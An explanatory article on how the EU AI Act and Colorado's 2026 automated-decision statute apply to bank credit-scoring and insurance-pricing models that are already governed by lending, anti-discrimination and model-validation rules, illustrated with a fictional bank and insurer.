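# Adding AI laws to the existing rules for credit and insurance models

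## The existing rules for credit and insurance models and the AI laws being added

A credit scoring model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to fail to repay a loan. An insurance pricing model estimates what a customer's claims will cost, so the insurer can set a premium. Lenders and insurers have used such models for decades, under rules that require them to explain refusals, avoid discrimination and check that the models are sound. Since 2024, legislators have been adding laws that regulate artificial intelligence or automated decisions across many sectors. The most important for credit and insurance are the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado statute of 2026.

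The *existing rules* are the lending, insurance, bank-supervision and data-protection rules that applied to credit and insurance models before the AI laws. The *AI laws* are the newer statutes that apply across sectors, and *layering* means applying them to models that the existing rules already govern.

### How scoring and pricing models work

A lender builds a scoring model from records of past loans. The records show each borrower's income, debts and payment history at the time of application, and whether the borrower later defaulted (failed to repay). A computer uses them to estimate how income, debts and payment history relate to default, and the lender applies the result to new applicants.

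Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each fact a weight and adds up the weighted facts. A toy version with three inputs might look like this:

z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) + 2.0 × (share of income spent on debt) − 0.05 × (years in current job)

A second formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the total, z, into a probability of default. An applicant with one missed payment, 40% of income going to debt and four years in the same job has a z of −1.6 and a default probability of about 17%. Without the missed payment, z falls to −2.4 and the probability to about 8%. Anyone reading the formula can see that a missed payment adds 0.8 to z for every applicant, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2.

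Gradient boosting builds its estimate in small steps. The computer starts with the same guess for everyone, say the average default rate of 5%, and compares it with what happened. The guess was too low by 0.95 for a borrower who defaulted and too high by 0.05 for one who repaid. The computer then fits a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the borrower, to predict those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to a running total. It works out the remaining errors, fits another tree and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

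The sum of all those trees can capture patterns that a plain list of weights misses unless a modeller adds them by hand. For example, a missed payment may matter a great deal for someone with heavy debts and hardly at all for someone with none. Capturing such patterns usually makes gradient boosting more accurate than logistic regression. But because the effect of a missed payment differs between applicants, no single number can describe it. To tell a refused applicant which facts counted most, the lender needs a further calculation on top of the model, and different methods can give different answers.

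A lender turns an applicant's probability of default, p, into a decision by setting a cut-off, the level of risk above which it refuses the loan. Suppose the lender earns 60 euros on a repaid loan and loses 540 euros on a default. Its expected profit is (1 − p) × 60 − p × 540, which is positive only while p is below 60/600, or 10%. With the cut-off at 10%, the applicant at 17% is refused, and the same applicant without the missed payment gets the loan. Moving the cut-off changes who receives credit even if the model stays the same, so an examiner who looks only at the model misses part of the decision. Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, in which case a worse score leads to a more expensive loan rather than a refusal.

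The usual measure of how well a score ranks risks is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect ranking. For example, if a model gave two defaulters risks of 17% and 8%, and three repayers risks of 3%, 5% and 12%, it ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is about 0.83.

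The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. If a model wrongly doubled everyone's predicted probability of default, its AUC would not change, but a lender with a 10% cut-off would turn away many people it ought to accept. Model checkers therefore also test calibration, which is how closely predicted default rates match actual ones.

Insurance pricing works in the same way but produces a different output. A motor insurer typically estimates how often a driver will claim and how much an average claim will cost, then multiplies the two. Six claims a year per hundred drivers at 4,000 euros each give a basic cost of 240 euros per driver. The insurer then adjusts this for the individual, perhaps multiplying by 1.5 for a new driver and 0.8 for a car kept in a garage, which gives 288 euros before expenses and profit. A life insurer multiplies the chance of death in a given year by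 the sum insured. Insurers can use close relatives of logistic regression or gradient boosting for these estimates, with the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. Refusals are less central than in lending, and insurance models help or harm people mainly through the price.

### The three existing duties

The first group of duties concerns explaining decisions. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice with the specific main reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires additional disclosures if the lender relied on a credit report. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to information about significant automated decisions and the right to contest them. EU consumer credit law adds a right to have an automated credit assessment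 explained.

The second family of rules prohibits discrimination. American lenders again face the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits. State law bars American insurers from "unfair discrimination", which roughly means charging different prices for the same risk. In the EU, lenders and insurers must follow national laws that implement equal-treatment directives. Under a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, insurers there can no longer base premiums on a customer's sex.

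The third is validation, in which experts independent of the developers check that a model is sound and works as intended. EU banks and insurers must have their models validated mainly under the capital rules meant to keep them solvent, which for insurers are called Solvency II. In the US, validation practice at banks grew out of 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. State insurance departments examine insurers' rates.

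Different bodies wrote these three families of rules for different purposes. Bank supervisors want validation because bad models lose banks money, but a validated model can still treat one group of applicants badly. A lender can also send a correct refusal notice about a decision from a poorly built model. Anyone who claims that an AI law merely repeats the existing rules has to specify which of the three families it repeats.

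### The AI laws and their timetable

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and places the heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among the high-risk uses. The Commission argues that the law is needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they struggle to judge whether it wronged them, and existing legislation does not protect them enough. Its examples are hiring and public benefits. The case is harder to make for lending, since lenders have long had to explain their refusals, and the Act's value there depends on what it adds to the existing rules.

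Firms with high-risk systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended that deadline by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the group that includes credit and insurance models. Legislators did this mainly because the technical standards that would show firms how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The extension does not change the duties themselves. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessments, the formal checks before a system goes into use, take a long time to put in place.

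A second provision may matter more to some lenders than the new date. According to the recitals to the amendment, a system already lawfully in use when the duties begin can stay in use without meeting them as long as its design remains unchanged. After a significant design change, all the high-risk requirements apply. A bank could therefore put a model into service in late 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new requirements. To do so, it would have to leave the design alone while the economy and its customers changed, which is poor practice under the existing duty to keep models sound. How long a model stays exempt will depend on which changes authorities count as significant.

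Parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on the most harmful practices, including social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Firms must also support AI training for their staff, a duty that the amendment softened.

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis, who had complained of its complexity when he signed it, signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the main change was to replace the risk-management and impact-assessment duties with notices and consumer rights.

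The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, including those in lending and insurance. A firm must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences a decision. If the decision goes against the consumer, the firm has thirty days to give a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The consumer can then ask the firm to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. Firms must keep records for three years. The Act makes some allowance for lenders that already send federal notices and for insurers under Colorado's insurance-algorithm law.

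Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must first give a firm sixty days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed and the firm has not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of one additional employee. With that budget, the department is unlikely to investigate most firms unless consumers complain.

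The attorney general must also write detailed rules before 1 January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October. A revised draft of 6 October kept the January start. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups, including banks, objected that the rules might conflict with existing laws and that firms had too little time, as Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that this promise is not binding and asked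 for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but it is right that the promise is not legally binding.

A court order gives firms stronger protection. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law on constitutional grounds. The federal government joined on its side, arguing that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination itself pushed firms to discriminate. The parties agreed to a pause. The order of 27 April, in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, forbids the attorney general to begin any enforcement or investigation under the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session. It covers violations up to fourteen days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file, and its wording is not limited to violations involving xAI.

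Commentators have disagreed about when that motion is due. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the signing of the new law, which gives 11 June. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also treated a replacement law as one of two possible triggers. The order refers to the final adoption of rules implementing the 2024 law or its replacement, and the docket listed no motion as of 16 November, which is consistent with a deadline that runs from the final rules. On that reading, Colorado's law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce its notice duties for some weeks or months. Even after enforcement begins, a lender that sent a defective notice in January would seem to be safe from state action under this Act, but not from action under federal lending law or Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes. Much of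 what the lawsuit challenged is also gone, since the duty of care that xAI and the federal government attacked no longer exists.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares Colorado's Act with California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules cover lending but not insurance, and they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's threshold is lower, because a score that only guides a loan officer can count if it affects the outcome. The same scoring model could therefore fall under one state's rules but not the other's.

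In the EU, the existing rules remain in place and the new ones are late. In the US, states are adding rules while federal regulators cut back theirs on lending discrimination and model validation. A European bank that complains of duplication can point to two full sets of duties, at least from December 2027. For an American bank, a state requirement that seemed redundant when it was drafted may end up as the only one left on its subject. The federal cutbacks affect US insurers less, because states have always been their main regulators.

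### An example to follow

A fictional group of companies can illustrate what these rules require at each step. The group's bank has $50 billion in assets and lends to consumers in one EU country and in Colorado. It scores applicants in both places with a gradient-boosted model that its own staff built. A sister company sells life and motor insurance in the same two markets and prices it with its own models.

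Under the AI Act, the firm that develops a system is its *provider* and the firm that uses it is its *deployer*, each with separate duties. The bank is both because it builds the model itself. Colorado draws a similar line between developers and deployers, but a firm that builds a system for internal use and does not offer it to others does not count as a developer, so the bank has only a deployer's duties there.

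In December 2026 the bank must already provide explanations, fair treatment and validation for its model in both markets. Its Colorado notices must be ready by 1 January 2027, under rules that were still in draft at the end of October. In Europe it has until 2 December 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, or longer if it does not change the design of its current model. The sister company must handle life and motor insurance pricing differently, because only life insurance pricing falls in the Act's high-risk category.

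## Deciding which models the AI laws cover

The heaviest duties apply to only some of the group's models, so the group must first sort them. Under the AI Act, it has to decide whether a model is an AI system, whether the model's intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and whether an exception applies. Then the group must work out whether it is the provider, the deployer or both. Colorado's test is broader and considers how much a tool influences a decision.

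The main guide to the European half is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, advises firms to expect national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and to document their reasons if they depart from it. The Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December, so the classification guidance could still change.

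### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Whether a model counts as an AI system depends mostly on whether it infers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) includes supervised learning, where a computer learns from examples labelled with the right answer, as one way to meet this requirement. The bank's gradient-boosted model clearly qualifies because it learned from past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted. It still qualifies even though the bank froze it before putting it to use, because the definition doesn't require a system to be able to keep learning.

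Models that follow rules written by people are harder to classify. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute such rules, so a credit manager's checklist would seem to be excluded. Yet the Commission counts expert systems as AI, even though they apply specialists' knowledge encoded as rules. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic behind the examples of what does and doesn't count as AI.

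### The dispute over logistic regression

For lenders, the most important unclear case is logistic regression. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say the definition of an AI system does not cover systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasoned that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and treated many years of settled use as a sign of this. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, a report for the news service MLex, interpreted this as excluding systems based on logistic regression.

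The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, disagreed, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the passage concerns only tools that make optimisation work better. The Commission's own examples support that reading. One is a weather simulation that runs faster because a learned model approximates the behaviour of clouds, whereas a scorecard helps decide who gets a loan. ICCL added that under the recitals any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, and that the age of a method should be irrelevant.

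The council's reading fits the wording better. The Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage of a system's life, while a logistic regression scorecard gets its weights by learning from past loans. But the Commission also warns against automatic lists of which systems are covered and which are not, so a bank cannot safely rely on either reading.

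The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's large banks, asked legislators to end the uncertainty. Its opinion of 13 March proposed that generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, should not count as high-risk when banks use them for credit scoring. The ECB argued that a small, stable set of weights fully explains how such a model works, while the Act's heavy requirements were designed mainly for complex models that nobody can interpret. It also argued that banks have long used linear models under close supervision, so extra duties would add costs without reducing much risk. The ECB already exempts these models from the stricter expectations it applies to complex capital models. Its request covers only standalone models, not those that form part of a larger AI system.

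A model that anyone can read can still disadvantage a group. For example, a bank might use the toy formula from the previous section, with its 10% cut-off, to assess two applicants who have missed no payments and spend 45% of their income on debt. One has been in the same job for four years and gets a default probability of 9.1%. The other returned to work a year ago after caring for children and gets 10.4%. The bank lends to the first and refuses the second. If women in that market more often have short job tenures, the formula will refuse more of them, although sex is not one of its inputs. Anyone can see the weight of −0.05 per year in the job, but nobody can tell from it how many women the bank is refusing, or whether another measure would predict default equally well.

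The European Commission lists credit scoring as high-risk mainly because a score can shut people out of essential services, especially through discrimination, rather than because the models are opaque. The ECB also weakens its own point about existing supervision by saying in the same opinion that bank supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act, because their mandate is different. Its argument is a good reason to lighten the explanation and documentation duties for readable models, but not to drop the requirements aimed at discrimination.

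The Commission did not take up the ECB's request in the general part of its May draft, which refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition. All these arguments predate Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment that delayed the high-risk duties. A bank that hopes to rely on an exclusion should therefore start from the current definition and high-risk list. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks every change in the full text. Unless the bank finds an express exclusion in that text, it is prudent to plan for the scorecard as a high-risk system.

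### The credit and insurance uses on the list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that concern the group. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, or establish their credit score. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance.

Whether a model counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a vendor markets a tool for general use and its examples promote credit scoring, excluding that use in the terms of service does not exempt the tool. Putting a loan officer between the score and the decision does not exempt it either. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires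 it for high-risk systems.

Point 5(b) is about people's access to essential services. The Commission counts ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and higher credit card limits as essential, but not premium credit cards, loans for leisure travel or borrowing to trade securities. A model that scores both kinds of product is high-risk, and a provider that claims its system serves only non-essential products must show this. The bank's model scores applicants for every consumer loan, so this distinction does not exempt it. A system that assesses only companies is outside the list, even when the bank also checks the owner who is backing the company's loan. A system that scores sole traders using business data alone is also outside the list, although sole traders are natural persons.

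Pricing systems are treated differently in credit than in life and health insurance. In credit, a system that only sets interest rates is outside point 5(b), even if it uses the result of a credit assessment, but a system that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is inside. If a bank split that process into two systems, only the pricing system would fall outside. However, the Commission also says that components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. These two positions would conflict if a separate pricing tool quoted a rate so high that the applicant gave up, and the draft contains no example of this case. In life and health insurance, a system that either assesses risk or sets prices is high-risk.

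National definitions of life and health insurance vary, so it is not always clear which products the AI laws cover. The Commission would include accident and sickness policies, long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. The sister company should therefore check any insurance it sells alongside the bank's loans. Car insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products are excluded. A system that predicts medical costs for a whole risk group and turns them into a premium is included, although it prices no one individually. A system that helps design a new life insurance product is excluded as long as it assesses no individual's risk. Handling claims under an existing health policy is also excluded, even though a wrongly rejected claim can hurt a customer as much as a high premium. Insurance law sets insurers'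 duties for the models left off the list.

### Fraud checks and other exceptions

Point 5(b) contains an exception for detecting financial fraud, which typically covers tools that spot forged payslips or altered identity cards. The European Commission requires fraud detection to be the tool's main purpose. If it is, the tool stays exempt even if the bank later uses its output in a credit assessment. Money-laundering checks do not fall under the exception, but point 5(b) normally does not cover them anyway because they do not measure creditworthiness. It does cover them if a bank builds one system that both checks for money laundering and assesses creditworthiness.

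Life and health insurers have no such exception. If a life underwriting system includes a fraud feature, the whole system is high-risk unless the feature is really a separate system.

The Act also has a general exemption for listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. It can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their finances or reliability. Credit scoring is profiling, so a scoring model cannot qualify. A tool that only turns scanned payslips into a table might qualify if it is genuinely separate from the scoring system. Its provider must then document why the exemption applies and register the tool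 in an EU database. Authorities can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Several tools used around a loan are outside the list, so they don't need the filter. They include systems that value collateral, sort customers for marketing, handle complaints or monitor existing loans for signs of trouble. A chatbot that tells applicants how an answer could change their chances is also outside the list, as long as it plays no part in the assessment.

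### Why the capital model is outside

Banks with permission to use the "internal ratings-based" approach estimate default risks with their own models and use the results to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. According to the recitals to the AI Act, systems used to calculate capital requirements under EU law should not count as high-risk. The reasoning is that a poor capital model threatens the bank's solvency rather than shutting individuals out of credit, as a poor scoring model does.

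The models banks use to approve credit and the internal models they use to calculate capital are closely related. Both estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and the capital rules require a bank's internal models to play an essential role in approving credit, a requirement supervisors call the use test. Regulators do not want a bank to hold capital based on one view of risk and lend based on another.

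The European Commission classifies each system separately. A system used for both credit scoring and calculating capital is high-risk, even if calculating capital is its main job. If a bank uses separate systems, only the scoring system is high-risk, even if either system uses the other's output. The use test alone does not make the capital model high-risk. Whether a bank has one system or two depends on the software, objectives, inputs and outputs in each case, and firms and authorities may disagree. The European Central Bank warned that separate authorities could then give conflicting advice on linked models.

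A model already in use loses its exemption from the high-risk duties if its design changes significantly. For credit scoring within the internal ratings approach, the Commission says the capital rules' definition of a material change will also help show whether a design change is significant. Banks have experience with that definition.

### Provider, deployer or both

The bank is both provider and deployer of its loan model, and the insurer is both for its own life model. A bank that buys a high-risk system normally starts as only a deployer. It takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

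A bank can become the provider of an AI system by accident if it puts a licensed tool to a new use. For example, it might license a tool that sorts customers into marketing groups, and a branch team might start using the groups to decide who gets an overdraft. The bank has then turned a low-risk tool into a credit assessment, and is now responsible for the software as its provider even though it did not write it. A lender that only buys scores is in a different position. In the European Commission's example, a credit agency runs a scoring system and passes the scores to lenders. The agency is the deployer, and its system is high-risk even though the lenders make the loan decisions.

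### Colorado's test

Colorado's statute covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology does not have to learn or infer, so logistic regression is plainly included. A smaller version of the European dispute remains, because the statute excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender that keeps its scorecard in a spreadsheet might argue that regression is not machine learning.

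The technology is covered when it "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one on a loan or an insurance policy. Its output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant or limiting the options. Clerical and trivial uses are not covered. The attorney general may add presumptions and examples by rule.

Colorado's test, unlike the European one, depends on how the firm uses the tool. If loan officers see a score but decide entirely on other evidence, the system is still high-risk in Europe because its purpose is scoring, while in Colorado the bank could argue that the law does not cover it. The bank would need records showing that officers did not rely on the score, since officers who see a number tend to use it.

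Colorado's new statute also covers some pricing that point 5(b) does not. A separate tool that sets interest rates can be covered if its prices are likely to limit or effectively deny access to credit. The statute does not cover fraud prevention or money-laundering controls. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant with the new statute in their insurance business, so it has little practical effect on the sister company.

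### Six of the group's models

The table shows the results of both tests for six models. The card score is a logistic regression model for ordinary credit cards, and the fraud model looks for forged documents.

| Model | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression card score | Disputed; plan for high-risk | Covered if it influences the decision |
| Gradient-boosted loan model | High-risk, point 5(b); bank is provider and deployer | Covered; bank is deployer only |
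| Capital model | Not high-risk if a separate system | Not covered unless its output influences loan decisions |
| Fraud model | Not high-risk while fraud detection is its main purpose | Fraud prevention excluded |
| Life underwriting model | High-risk, point 5(c) | Within the statute's scope, but insurer deemed compliant if the insurance-algorithm law applies to it |
| Motor pricing model | Not high-risk | Within scope if prices could limit access, with the same deemed compliance |

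A firm can misclassify a tool by relying on its name. Suppose the bank's fraud team adds a feature that predicts which borrowers will never make a first payment. The team may think of those borrowers as fraudsters, but some will have lost their jobs, and the European Commission defines creditworthiness as both the ability and the willingness to pay. If predicting non-payment becomes the tool's main function, the tool is assessing credit, whatever the bank calls it. The inventory should record how each output is used, and someone should check it again whenever a team finds a new use.

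A costlier mistake would be to replace the gradient-boosted model with logistic regression purely to escape the AI Act. Suppose the bank approves 8,000 loans a year, and the weaker model raises the share of defaulters among them from 4% to 4.5%. That means 40 more defaults and, if the number of loans stays the same, 40 people refused who would have repaid. At the previous section's profit and loss per loan, the switch costs the bank 24,000 euros a year. The bank might find that cheaper than compliance, but the refused applicants would also lose out. The exemption may not exist, and even under the ECB's proposal the bank would lose it if the regression became part of a more complex AI system. The bank's duties in Colorado would stay the same.

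## Working out where existing compliance already counts

The bank's loan model falls under both AI laws, but to satisfy the existing rules, its staff have already written development records, a validation report, performance reports and procedures for changing the model. Before they write anything new, they need to know which of these documents count towards compliance with the AI laws, and on what conditions. This varies by duty because legislators have several ways of linking a new law to an old one.

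### Ways of joining two sets of rules

Suppose the existing rules require a bank to make ten checks on a model, and a new AI law lists eight, five of which are the same. The legislator could exempt banks from the new law or deem them compliant, meaning that obeying the existing rules counts as obeying the new law. Either way, banks have to make the original ten checks but not the three new ones. However, an exempt bank that breaks the existing rules breaks only those rules, while a bank relying on deemed compliance may also break the new law.

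Some laws let the bank merge the two procedures, which leaves it with thirteen checks, each made once. If the new law doesn't provide for merging, both sets of duties apply in full. The bank then makes eighteen checks because it repeats five of them, perhaps on different forms for different authorities. A clause that lets one notice serve both laws is a form of merging. The bank sends one letter instead of two, but that letter must still contain what each law requires.

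Exemption and deemed compliance save the most work, but they also drop the three new checks, which were presumably the reason for passing the AI law. They therefore make sense only where the existing rules already deal with the harm in question. Merging keeps those checks, but someone has to work out which five checks are the same.

A legislator can also choose not to pass a general AI law, as the United Kingdom has so far done. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. For lenders and insurers, the Financial Conduct Authority relies largely on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has had model risk principles in force since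 May 2024 that cover both AI models and older ones.

British firms avoid the sorting that the AI Act requires, because few of their obligations depend on whether logistic regression counts as AI. But any gap in the existing rules stays open. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles bind only banks with permission to use internal models for their capital, so they don't cover smaller lenders or insurers, which also score and price people. A London bank whose model scores applicants in the EU still has to do the sorting, because the AI Act applies when a system's output is used there.

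### The AI Act's clauses for financial institutions

Several duties in the AI Act have separate clauses that let banks and insurers count existing compliance, though the Act exempts neither outright. The recital explaining these clauses (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls the two most generous ones "limited derogations" meant to avoid overlaps. It extends the same treatment to insurers and insurance intermediaries, so the sister company can use the clauses for its life model.

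**Quality management.** A provider must have written policies for designing, testing, documenting and changing a high-risk system, and for deciding who is accountable for it. The European Commission's *Article 17*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists thirteen elements. Any firm that already has a quality system under sectoral EU law may add the elements to it. The Act goes further for financial institutions, treating ten of the elements as fulfilled if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

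The bank must also take account of the Act's technical standards, known as harmonised standards. It is unclear how much a standard written for AI developers should add to a bank's general governance. Banking law requires clear responsibilities and sound controls only in broad terms, so a bank could comply with a policy that hardly mentions software. A cautious bank will compare the standard with its own model policy and fill any obvious gaps.

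As deployer, the bank must monitor the model in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a financial institution fulfils this duty too by following its governance rules. Under the same paragraph, a deployer must suspend a system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The clause on financial institutions mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so the safer reading is that the duties to suspend and alert remain, and that a bank relying on its governance rules still needs someone with the authority to switch the model off.

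Deployers must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically, normally for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records they hold under financial services law. That covers storage, but the system must still be able to produce the logs, and an older scoring engine may record only the final score.

**Documentation.** *Article 18* has a similar clause for the technical documentation, which describes how the provider built and tested the system. The provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes into service, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. If the bank launches a new loan model in March 2028, it should plan to keep the file until March 2038, even if its own policy allows it to destroy model records sooner. The clause does not change what the file must contain.

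**Monitoring by the provider.** The bank has a second monitoring duty because it built the model. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 72, printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, lets financial institutions build the required elements into their existing monitoring systems, provided the result gives an equivalent level of protection. The Act deems the bank compliant when it monitors as a user, but when it monitors as a developer, its existing system must still include these elements. The same team will probably produce the same quarterly report for both duties, so the stricter developer clause will in practice set the standard for that report.

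The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. A bank that waits for the new template will have little time to adapt its reports.

**Incident reports.** Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, generally within fifteen days of learning of them. The European Commission's *Article 73* narrows this duty for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. These providers report only breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, not incidents such as deaths or damage to property. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on these reports counts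 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on information technology failures in finance, as equivalent.

This clause spares the bank very little reporting for a scoring model. A loan score is unlikely to kill anyone or damage property, and the bank must still report the one kind of incident it might well cause. Suppose the model runs as designed but refuses women at a rate that breaks equal-treatment law. The bank has nothing to report under DORA, because no server has failed and no data has leaked, but it must report under the AI Act. The draft guidance also expects a deployer to inform the provider within 24 hours, so in this bank the lending department would have a day to tell the modelling team.

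**Risk management.** Article 9 requires a provider to identify and reduce the risks a system poses, and to keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. Firms that already have internal risk procedures under other EU laws may combine them with the Article 9 process. A bank can therefore use its existing risk committee and forms, but it has to change what the forms cover, because banking rules mainly address risk to the bank, while Article 9 addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

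The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the bank lowers its cut-off from a 10% probability of default to 8% and refuses 220 more applicants, of whom 20 would have defaulted. Using the earlier figures of 540 euros lost per default and 60 earned per repaid loan, it avoids 10,800 euros in credit losses and gives up 12,000 euros in profit. The credit risk report shows an improvement, but it does not cover the 200 people who would have repaid, or whether most of them belong to one group.

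Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but "only to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The bank therefore has to check whether that other law covers every loan the model scores.

Several of the Act's heaviest duties have no clause for financial institutions. The bank must design the model for human oversight and assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and no clause accepts DORA compliance as meeting the cybersecurity requirement. It must also write instructions for use, carry out a conformity assessment, register the system and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. The fundamental rights impact assessment is linked to data-protection law but not to banking law.

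The ten quality-management elements that the Act treats as fulfilled include the bank's procedures for managing data. Article 10, which sets the requirements for the data themselves, contains no such clause. A bank with flawless procedures could therefore still have a training file that fails Article 10.

### The European Banking Authority's mapping

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works towards common rules and supervision for banks, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking law. It consisted of a factsheet and a letter to the European Commission, with matching provisions listed in an annex to the letter. For each of the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, the EBA looked for banking and payments provisions on the same subject and graded the overlap.

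*No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025), by the compliance news service Vixio, gives the results. The EBA rated only one pair of obligations "fully aligned", its top grade, which meant that they were "substantively identical". These were the right to an explanation in the AI Act and the same right in the Consumer Credit Directive. Most of the others were "partially aligned" or "complementary". The EBA left roughly a third unrated because banking law had no comparable provision. It found "no significant contradictions" but warned that firms would have to work to fit the two frameworks together.

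The single full match is less useful to the bank than it seems, because the AI Act's right to an explanation already doesn't apply where other EU law provides one. The middle grades matter more. *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, lists some of the pairs. The AI Act's monitoring duty complements the requirement in the capital rules to identify, manage and report risks. Its duty to keep logs complements record-keeping rules for banks and payment firms, and its incident reporting duty complements the one in DORA. Two complementary reporting duties can still cover entirely different incidents, as the example of the model that refuses women shows.

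Linklaters says the exercise concerned credit scoring. Vixio reports that it also covered life and health insurance, but the laws it compared were for banks and payment firms, so the sister company should not rely on the results for its life model.

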